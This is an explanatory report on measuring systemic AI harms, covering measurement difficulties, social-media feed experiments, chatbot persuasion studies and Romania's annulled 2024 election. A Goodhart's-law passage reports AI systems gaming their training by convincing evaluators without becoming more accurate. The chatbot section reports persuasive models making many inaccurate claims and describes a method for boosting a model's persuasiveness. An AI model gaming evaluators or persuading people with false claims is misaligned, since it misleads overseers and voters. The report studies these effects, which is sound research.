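# Measuring systemic and collective AI risks: democratic harm, worker safety and ecosystem effects

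## What systemic harm is and why it is hard to measure

Systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads through or damages a whole system, such as an electorate, a labour market or an ecosystem. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace the term to finance in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. It became established there in the 1980s and 1990s as a name for shocks that pass from one institution to the next. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott's 2003 definition, still among the most cited, is the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". European legislators have since used the term in two laws, one on online platforms and one on AI, where it has narrower legal meanings.

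Many harms from AI, including some grave ones, are not systemic. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected to a child murder. That harm had one victim and came from one set of words. If millions of smaller falsehoods in chatbot answers left people slightly less willing to believe anything they read, including evidence in court, the harm would be systemic, and nobody could trace it to a single answer or name the victim.

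Collective harm is damage to a group or institution that is more than the sum of the injuries to individuals. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that each person's share is hard to notice or prove. The two often occur together but can also occur separately. A billing error that takes one cent from each of a hundred million bank accounts is diffuse but not collective, because the total harm is just the sum of the individual losses. An election whose result half the country refuses to accept is a collective harm, because adding up what each voter lost would miss most of the harm.

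### Four dimensions

Hacker and colleagues compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety, climate research and the study of complex systems, and found four recurring dimensions: scale, collective nature, irreversibility and complexity. Software that ranks job applicants illustrates all four. If it marks down one applicant unfairly, it wrongs one person. If most large employers in a country rely on the same model, the same people lose out everywhere, and the harm has scale. It becomes collective when being denied jobs leads to being denied housing and credit, and the whole group ends up with less influence in public life than the number of rejections would suggest. It may be irreversible, since people can't regain the years they should have spent building a career, even if the model is corrected. And it is complex because employers, lenders and landlords react to one another's decisions,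 with cascading effects that nobody could have fully predicted from the model alone.

Hacker and colleagues apply the dimensions to three disputed cases (discrimination at scale, false statements produced by language models, and environmental damage), and all three qualify as systemic. The dimensions exclude isolated incidents, such as a single biased output or a wrong birthday. But they have no thresholds, so how much of a population a harm must reach, or how hard it must be to undo, remains a matter of judgement. The framework is therefore a decent guide to what an investigator should look for, but it is poorly suited to deciding borderline cases.

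The features that make a harm systemic also explain much of why it is hard to measure. When a harm is widespread enough, few unaffected people are left to compare against. A collective harm may not show up in any one person's medical file or payslip, and when effects cascade, there is rarely a single cause to find. Waiting for better measurements can let damage occur that can't be undone.

### What a measurement needs

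To say that an AI system caused a harm, and how much harm, investigators need six things. The first is a definition of the harm. The second is an indicator, something countable that stands in for a harm nobody can observe directly. The third is a baseline, the indicator's level before or without the system. The fourth is a counterfactual, what would have happened without the system or with a different design. The fifth is attribution, which means assigning the measured change to one cause or one company among several. The sixth, which applies to all the others, is a time horizon, the period over which investigators expect the harm to appear and look for it.

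The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describes a study that has most of what is needed to measure a harm. Clinicians began to use AI to help them find tumours, and the feared harm was that they would lose the skill themselves. The indicator was how well they detected tumours without AI, which had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it. The study therefore has a definition of the harm, a countable indicator, a baseline and a time horizon. Its counterfactual is weaker, because comparing before with after assumes that nothing else in the clinics changed in those months. Conditions for measurement are about as favourable here as they get, since the study covers one profession and one task, with a correct answer to check against.

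Most work on measuring the social effects of AI does not measure the harm itself. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and classified each by the part of an AI system it examines and the harm it is meant to indicate. About 57% examine the model and 43% its output (a measure can count under both), while only a quarter examine how people interact with the output. Nearly half concern fairness, while sustainability, dignity and responsibility have a handful each. A typical fairness measure compares how often a model makes favourable decisions for members of different groups. This can reveal a hazard, such as uneven loan approvals, but few of the papers go on to measure the resulting harm, such as a family going without a loan. Many also give no threshold at which a result should prompt a design change. The review is a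 fairly damning picture of what AI researchers have been measuring, though it covers only computing venues up to August 2023 and so leaves out economists and epidemiologists, who routinely measure outcomes.

### Where the chain breaks

Systemic harm can be hard to measure because there is no agreed definition of what is being harmed. The EU's law on online platforms lists "civic discourse" among the things that large platforms may put at risk. According to Hacker and colleagues, its drafters gave no detailed guidance on the term because member states disagreed about platforms' responsibility for political speech. One researcher could reasonably measure civic discourse by the share of false claims in circulation, another by hostility between opponents, and a third by the range of views that people encounter. One of these measures can improve while another worsens. For example, a platform that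 removes angry posts may reduce hostility but also narrow the range of views. Michele Loi and colleagues, whose work Hacker and colleagues discuss, call this a convergence problem. Different disciplines can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to force agreement. Human autonomy also lacks a consensus definition, which Bengio and colleagues list among the reasons why AI's effects on it are so hard to evaluate.

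Even after defining systemic harm, an investigator has to find something to count, and what is easy to count is often irrelevant. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists and other experts, says in its preliminary report, published in July, that the existing evidence consists of snapshots such as engagement metrics, documented harms and case studies, "but not the cumulative trajectory". The panel also reviewed more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that some have no measurement tools and others count only inputs.

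Indicators also become unreliable once people treat them as targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A regulator who scores platforms by the number of user complaints gives them a reason to hide the complaint button. AI training provides clearer examples. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers rewarded AI systems for answers that human evaluators judged correct. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators but no more accurate. In another, developers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so those scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

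Baselines are missing because nobody recorded them before conversational AI spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and by the UN panel's count more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. OpenAI's own data indicate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs consistent with psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues convert to roughly 490,000 people. This figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT harms them, because some would have shown the same signs without it and there is no estimate of how many. A baseline can also shift because instruments improve. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how chemists in the late 1960s learned to detect substances at a few parts per billion. They then found traces of chemicals in many places, and public health advocates had to argue that the harms had been there all along.

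Diffuse harms undermine ordinary research methods mainly by making the counterfactual hard to establish. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. The rest are a poor comparison group because AI affects them too: they read text that AI wrote, compete for jobs with people who use it, and vote in the same elections. Effects on people outside the treated group are called spillovers, and they make comparisons between individuals misleading even in an otherwise sound study.

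Economists studying employment cannot observe a country without AI, so they compare occupations that are more and less exposed to it. Bengio and colleagues report that two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no relationship between exposure or adoption and overall employment, while several others found that employment has fallen since late 2022 for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations and held steady or grown for their older colleagues. Both findings can be true, but comparing occupations measures only the differences between them, so it would miss a small drop in hiring that AI caused in every occupation. The comparison can also overstate harm when demand spills over from one occupation to another. After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. If some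 clients moved their money from writing to programming, the programmers are no longer a neutral comparison group for the writers, and the gap between the two overstates the net loss.

Harms that appear to come from AI may also have other causes. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were rising rapidly, and rising rates tend to affect new hires before established staff. Some studies find that heavy users of AI companions are lonelier, but people with existing vulnerabilities also tend to use AI more, so loneliness may lead to chatbot use rather than result from it. Attributing harm to a particular company is even harder, because responsibility is divided among the developer of the model, the firm that builds an application on it, the organisation that deploys the application and the user. Hacker and colleagues place systemic failures at four levels: a single model that everyone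 relies on, several models that fail in the same way, a model inside a large platform, and a model inside an institution such as a police force. Only the first kind of failure has one obvious owner. When a platform's recommendation system spreads a chatbot's error to millions of people, each company can reasonably say that its own product did little harm alone.

The last difficulty is the long time horizon. Toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals", seemed to enlarge the livers of rats, and public research took decades to catch up. The chemicals stayed the same during that time, but AI developers alter their models all the time, and a small alteration can change how safe a model is. A ten-year study of chatbot use would span a series of products and produce an average over systems that nobody can use any more. A shorter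 study may pick up people's temporary adjustment to a new tool and miss the lasting effects.

### One extra case in 10,000

Even a perfectly defined harm, with one cause and no spillover, can be too thin to detect. Suppose that an illness normally strikes 50 people in every 10,000 each year, and that a popular AI product adds one more. The most trustworthy way to find the extra case is a randomised trial, in which researchers give the product to one group, withhold it from another, and count. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group, or arm, is

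n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the ordinary rate of the illness and d is the difference that the trial has to detect. The 16 reflects two conventional standards. Researchers want an 80% chance of finding an effect that is really there (the power of the trial), and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). The difference between two groups of n people has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), and to meet both standards d must be about 2.8 times as large: 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7, near enough to 16.

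Here p is 0.005 and d is 0.0001. The rule gives 16 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.0001², or about 8 million people in each arm, all of whom must stick to their assignment for a year. Ordinary clinical trials enroll far fewer people. Yet among 450 million people, roughly the population of the European Union, one extra case per 10,000 people means 45,000 extra cases a year.

Because the rule squares d, the required size grows very fast as the visible effect shrinks:

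| What the trial has to detect | Extra cases per 10,000 | People in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| An effect ten times as large | 10 | about 80,000 |
| The effect in the example | 1 | about 8 million |
| The same effect, when spillover gives the comparison group half of it | 0.5 | about 32 million |
| One company's share, when five companies contribute equally | 0.2 | about 199 million |

A trial with two arms of 199 million people each would need to include most of the EU's population, so requiring trial evidence before acting against one of the five companies effectively means never acting against it.

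Counting every case in the population makes it easier to rule out chance as the reason for a rise, but harder to rule out other causes. In an ordinary year the 450 million people would have 2.25 million cases, give or take about 1,500, so a jump of 45,000 would be far larger than chance variation. But that jump is a rise of 2%, which a mild recession, an ageing population or a change in how doctors record the diagnosis could also produce, and we cannot tell from the count alone which cause was responsible.

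The victims also cannot show that the product made them ill. Of every 51 people who fall ill while using it, 50 would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that it caused any given case is about 2%. A court that asks whether the product more likely than not caused the injury would have to dismiss every claim. If everyone who fell ill sued, the court would decide 98% of the cases correctly but would wrongly dismiss all 45,000 claims from people the product had made ill.

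A much smaller trial could detect the extra harm if all of it fell on one user in a hundred and researchers knew who those users were, say people with a particular medical history. Within that group the rate would triple, from 50 to 150 per 10,000. With p now set midway between the two rates, a trial would need only about 1,600 people in each arm, even though the total harm is the same as before. The harm was hard to detect in the larger trial because it was spread so thinly, so a good guess about who is vulnerable can help more than several million extra participants.

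### Acting before proof

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on research published before December 2025, covers only two systemic risks, those to labour markets and to human autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues have since narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to efforts such as the UN panel's. On autonomy, they cite several studies of individuals, such as the one on tumour detection. They call it highly speculative whether such losses add up to something that weakens institutions, and they say that methods to detect or measure an aggregate effect are lacking. The UN panel similarly finds that the path from individual conversations with AI to social cohesion and civic participation "remains poorly understood". It also finds no standardised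 measurement of AI's environmental costs across the full life cycle.

Both groups describe the result as an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, and those who wait may find that the harm has already happened. People who accept this description still disagree about what to do.

Some critics argue that a government should not regulate something as a risk until it can tie it to a defined outcome. A company with a duty to prevent harm to "civic discourse" cannot know whether it has complied, and officials get wide discretion to decide what political speech should look like. Andrea Palumbo, a legal scholar whom Hacker and colleagues cite, does not reject such duties outright, but raises the constitutional concern that the more vaguely legislators define a risk, the more political discretion they hand over and the weaker its democratic basis. Other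 critics expect "risk theatre", in which companies file assessments that appear to show safety but establish nothing. An older example of a rule criticised as too cautious is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which barred American regulators from approving any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. When the Food and Drug Administration used it to ban artificial sweeteners because of studies in rats, critics objected that the doses were unrealistic and that a law that ignored dose was bound to overreact. Mistaken caution can also harm patients, because AI already helps radiologists find breast cancer earlier, and a rule that slowed such tools down on a vague suspicion would delay some diagnoses.

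Others respond that proof arrives too late to be useful. DuPont found evidence that PFAS were dangerous and suppressed it. By the time independent scientists had established the harm, the chemicals were in drinking water and human blood. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader feared that chemical regulators could keep refining their estimates indefinitely and use that as a reason not to act, even though people living with the harms could already see them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres stated the conclusion as "do not wait" at the launch of the UN panel's report in July 2026 (UN News, 2026).

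If only an infeasibly large study could show whether a product makes 45,000 people ill a year, requiring that proof protects a harmful product, but anyone can also accuse a harmless one with little fear of refutation. Regulators then have to rely on a default assumption. Radiation regulators have done this since the 1950s. They cannot measure the cancers that very small doses cause, so they assume that risk falls in proportion to dose all the way down to zero. Other assumptions about low doses can yield estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. According to the essay on forever chemicals, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator in May 2025 to reconsider that assumption, without new epidemiological findings to justify the change. AI regulators face a harder problem because they have no agreed unit of dose. It could be hours of use, number of messages, or the share of a person's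 reading that a machine wrote.

The "Red Book", an influential 1983 report from the US National Research Council, advised agencies to keep risk assessment (how large the harm is and how sure we are) separate from risk management (what to do about it), and to state their assumptions openly where knowledge ran out. Disputes over low doses of chemicals continued, but it became easier to see whether people disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept. People still badly confuse the two when they argue about AI.

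How much the camps disagree depends on the proposed action. Banning a product that turns out to be harmless forfeits its benefits for as long as the ban lasts. A duty to record usage, injuries or energy consumption sacrifices far less and can lapse if the records show no harm. Sceptics who want a defined outcome before any rule need those records as much as people who fear irreversible harm do, and nobody can collect the 2026 baseline in 2031.

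## Experiments on voters with social media feeds and chatbots

Researchers can often run randomised trials on voters, which provide the counterfactual that most work on systemic harm lacks. The experiments cover two kinds of AI system. Feed algorithms choose and order the posts a user sees, largely by predicting what will hold their attention. Chatbots converse in writing, and researchers can instruct them to argue for a candidate or policy.

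### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest feed experiments date from the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics alter the feeds of consenting users. The academics took no money from Meta and controlled the final text of the papers, and Meta could not block a result. Three experiments ran from late September to late December 2020, and the results came out in July 2023.

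In one of them, a team led by the political scientist Andrew Guess studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some kept the normal algorithm, while others got a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a summary from Guess's own university, reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their attitudes did not detectably change, including their affective polarisation (hostility towards people who support the other party).

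Guess's team also removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users. Those users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, because most of the reshared news had come from trustworthy outlets. Their political attitudes again did not change.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether fears about echo chambers were justified. Their baseline came from the feeds of all active adult Facebook users in the United States, data that outsiders almost never get. The median user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, so strong echo chambers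 existed but were uncommon. News made up less than 7% of the median feed.

The team then ranked like-minded sources lower in the feeds of half of 23,377 participants for three months. These people saw an average of 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, against 143 in the control group. Much of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and only some of it to opposing ones. None of the eight attitudes the team had chosen in advance changed measurably, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, so 0.12 is small.) None of the 272 comparisons within subgroups showed an effect either.

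These results are precise, but they cover only a few months, and most participants had already used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture effects that build up over years. For ethical reasons, they only reduced exposure to like-minded sources, and they warn that increasing it might affect attitudes more than reducing it.

The blogger tecunningham (2023) roughly estimated how much the three experiments could have missed. The experiments put an upper limit of about 0.03 standard deviations on any effect on affective polarisation, measured on average after six weeks of treatment. Affective polarisation in the United States had grown by 1.1 standard deviations in forty years. But each experiment changed only part of what a participant saw, left the feeds of their friends and family unchanged, and took place after Facebook had already cut back partisan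 content sharply. Allowing roughly for these limitations, tecunningham guessed that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. At 20 times, the upper limit would be 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the forty-year rise.

The multiplier is a guess, and it shows only that the experiments don't rule out a large effect. tecunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in American polarisation, citing evidence from outside the experiments. Polarisation had been growing for two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent increase.

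### The control group's feed changed

The chronological-feed experiment had another weakness. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, later pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the Facebook feed around the 2020 election, many of them to make untrustworthy news less visible. The control group in Guess's experiment used that feed, so the baseline changed during the experiment, and Guess's paper did not mention the changes.

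Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess's team had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so a good part of that gap may come from Meta's temporary measures. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because they rest on different definitions of an untrustworthy source and cover periods that differ by some weeks. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of Meta's measures from that of other events after the vote.

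Guess and his co-authors had allowed in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat partly answers the objection, but it did not tell readers that the ranking system changed midway through the study. The change most weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects users from misinformation. The experiment still supports a narrower finding on attitudes, that people who left an unusually clean version of Facebook for a chronological feed did not change their politics within three months. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its product. In any experiment on a live platform, the product can change during the study, and a company that knows researchers are watching could exploit this.

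### Two experiments on X

Later researchers worked without the platform's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered the feed of X (formerly Twitter) before the user saw it. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. The experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users. For the first three days the extension changed nothing, which gave each participant a baseline.

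The extension then moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group, cutting exposure to them by 91%, and inserted extra ones for another. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts warmed by 2.11 degrees relative to their control group, and those who saw more cooled by 2.48. About three quarters noticed no change in their feed, so not many can have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

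Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of growing hostility between American parties. The comparison is correct but makes the shifts sound large, because that hostility has grown by only about 0.7 degrees a year. The true warming could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger changed by about five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the final survey, taken the day after the experiment ended, showed no detectable change. This is some reason to doubt that the warmth lasted either.

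Piccardi's team tested a feed of their own design. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's actual algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks. About 1,200 of the 4,965 who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

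Switching on X's algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes to the right, while switching it off did not change them, just as on Facebook. People who switched it on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did.

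Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users start following while the algorithm is on. At the end of the experiment, 11.7% of users who got the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users keep following the accounts the algorithm showed them after they turn it off, so they still see the posts. If this is right, an experiment that removes the algorithm for long-standing users, as the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds did, will miss much of its effect on them.

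Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study, deliberately avoiding the default, react differently to what an algorithm shows them. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the result, but the study did not measure personality. The findings also come from one platform under one owner in one summer.

Gauthier and colleagues found no change in partisanship or affective polarisation, the usual outcomes in this field. If they had measured only those two, they would have reported that X's algorithm has no political effect.

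### Chatbots that argue

Chatbot experiments have found larger shifts, though mostly measured within minutes of the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Participants who talked to the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved almost 12 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

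Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people had feared that AI would persuade voters by tailoring its message to each one. Telling models to use as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked better, making them 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points or so. The researchers also used a simple method to make a small model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at every turn, and sent the one with the best prediction. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model.

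In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Vargiu and Nai estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Lin's team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland (with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, respectively, according to Scientific American) and found larger effects. In The Star's news report *Studies* (2025), senior author David Rand says that about one in ten participants in those two countries switched their intended vote.

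The difference between the countries may reflect how settled voters' opinions already were. Most Americans had held opinions about Trump for years, and there was less left to change. In Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued over a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits.

By 2026, researchers were comparing AI with skilled human persuaders rather than advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare and to win. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters to compete against the AI did not close the gap. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the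 coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Limiting the length and speed of replies therefore has experimental support as a mitigation, at least against this kind of persuasion.

Changes in opinion may be a poor proxy for changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested 14,779 people and found that a chatbot could raise the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Most studies measure chatbots' effect on opinions, but an election authority that ranked chatbots by that effect might not learn which of them get people to act.

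Campaigns exist to change minds, and a voter who learns something true about a housing policy is better off, so persuasion is not a harm in itself. The harm is easier to identify in the chatbots' inaccurate claims. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when the researchers asked it to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a chatbot in the most persuasive configurations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. They don't think the falsehoods did the persuading. Instructing a chatbot to make facts up led to more inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. In the contest with the debaters, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

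### From one voter to an election

A 3-point effect in an experiment does not move an election by 3 points. A simple estimate of the change in a candidate's overall vote share multiplies three quantities:

Δ = r × s × k

Here r is the share of voters that the campaign reaches, s is the average shift among them, and k is the fraction of that shift remaining on polling day. Suppose a chatbot reaches 10% of voters and moves 3 in every 100 of them to its candidate, and half of that shift lasts until polling day. Then Δ is 0.10 × 3 × 0.5, or 0.15 percentage points.

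In an election with 10 million voters, that means 15,000 people change sides. The candidate's lead grows by 30,000 votes, or 0.3 points, because each convert adds a vote for the candidate and takes one from the rival. This would decide very few elections, but some are close enough, such as Georgia in 2020, which Joe Biden won by 0.24 points.

An effect of 0.15 percentage points would also be very hard to detect. Detecting it in an evenly split vote would take about 1.8 million people in each arm of a trial, by the rule of thumb in the previous section. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, twenty times the effect.

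The estimate is only as good as its inputs, and published experiments give a sense of how far they can vary:

| Assumption | Reached | Shift at first | Still there on polling day | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10% | 3 points | 50% | 0.15 points |
| One third lasts, as in Lin's US experiment after a month | 10% | 3 points | 33% | 0.10 points |
| A large shift and a long wait, as in the contest with debaters | 10% | 12.9 points | 15% | 0.19 points |
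| Few people are willing to talk to the chatbot | 1% | 3 points | 50% | 0.015 points |
| A rival uses an equally good chatbot on 8% of voters | 10% against 8% | 3 points | 50% | 0.03 points |

Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect fades within months. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The best evidence over a longer period comes from the contest with the debaters and its sequel with professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A chatbot that talks to voters in the week before an election therefore matters far more than the same chatbot months earlier, and anyone who monitors campaigns with limited staff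 should probably concentrate on the last few weeks.

Self-selection affects both how many people a chatbot reaches and how much it changes their views. Participants in the experiments were paid, and those in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a survey, a candidate's supporters are presumably the most willing to spend ten minutes with the candidate's chatbot, but Vargiu and Nai report that the chatbots worked best on opponents. Multiplying the average effect in the experiments by the number of real-world users would then overstate the total effect.

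A field experiment from November 2026 tested persuasion over a longer period, eight weeks, and found little effect on political views (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026)). This result fits the survey researchers' own doubts about exposure and attention, and it is evidence against expecting their 10-point shifts in daily life. It is less informative about elections, where an effect too small to matter to any individual can still be larger than the winning margin.

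The effects of opposing campaigns cancel out to the extent that both have the same tools, and Lin's chatbots could argue for either candidate. The danger to an election's result thus comes from unequal access, or from a developer that lets its model argue for only one side. Falsehoods from both sides add up, however. If two rival campaigns each used the most persuasive kind of chatbot from the 2025 experiments in a million conversations, the net effect on votes could be zero, but voters would still have read about 13 million inaccurate claims.

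Spillover can push the total the other way. A persuaded voter may persuade a spouse, which a survey of isolated strangers would not detect. The omission is probably more serious for feeds, because an algorithm that rewards angry posts gives politicians and journalists a reason to write them, and then everyone reads angrier posts, including people in the control group. To measure that effect, researchers would have to change the feed for whole towns or countries at once and compare those places.

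### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Spending on AI-generated political advertisements is much easier to measure than their effect on voters. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported in November 2026 that groups had spent $187 million promoting such advertisements in that month's US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The ratio is so large mainly because the 2024 figure it implies is low, at around $60,000.

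Spending gives a rough idea of how often people may have seen the advertisements, which helps estimate the exposure term in the formula above, but it does not measure the shift per viewer or how long that shift lasted. Estimating the effect of AI is also difficult because, without the software, most of these groups would presumably have bought advertisements made with cameras and actors. If an AI-made advertisement is exactly as persuasive as the filmed one it replaced, using AI changed no votes. The effect of AI is the difference in persuasion between the two versions, plus the effect of any extra advertisements that cheaper production made possible.

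About 90% of the AI-generated advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups, but Democratic advertisements made without AI could still have offset their influence on voters. The chatbot results can't be used to estimate the advertisements' effect because they come from conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and a short video that someone half-watches differs from both. Campaigns could measure the effect directly by showing an AI-made version of an advertisement in some randomly chosen districts and a filmed version in others, then surveying voters in both groups.

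## Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024

Experiments that estimate how much a message sways the average voter can't show whether online manipulation changed a particular election. Romania's Constitutional Court had to judge that in December 2024, after an outsider unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election. The country's intelligence services, TikTok and the European Commission examined the same campaign for different purposes.

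### From the first round to the rerun

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist independent, won the first round with 22.94% of the vote. His support in earlier polls had averaged 5%, according to the Polish think tank OSW (2024). Elena Lasconi, a pro-Western candidate, came second with 19.18%, fewer than 3,000 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. The run-off between Georgescu and Lasconi was due on 8 December.

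The European Court of Human Rights, in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), sets out what happened next. On 28 November the Supreme Council of National Defence, convened by President Klaus Iohannis, reported cyberattacks and said that one candidate had enjoyed "massive exposure and preferential treatment" on TikTok. The Constitutional Court had meanwhile ordered a recount after a losing candidate complained, and on 2 December it confirmed the result. On 4 December Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes the council had discussed. On 6 December the Constitutional Court, acting on its own initiative, unanimously annulled the whole election. International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024) records that Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off.

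*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the judges' reasons. The judges said that social media algorithms had aggressively promoted one candidate, whose material lacked the labels required by Romanian law for electoral advertising. He had also declared zero campaign spending, which the intelligence notes contradicted. The judges also blamed the use of AI, but did not identify a particular tool. The most relevant AI system here is the recommender system behind TikTok's "For You" feed.

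The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest services. The Commission asked TikTok for information on 29 November, ordered it to preserve data on 5 December and opened formal proceedings on 17 December (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). It suspects that TikTok failed to assess and mitigate risks to elections. The case covers TikTok's policies on political advertisements and paid political content, as well as coordinated manipulation of its recommender system (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*).

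Romania held the election again in May 2025, after the electoral authorities barred Georgescu from running. George Simion, a nationalist whom Georgescu supported, won the first round with about 41%. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, then beat him in the run-off with 53.6%.

### What the investigators counted

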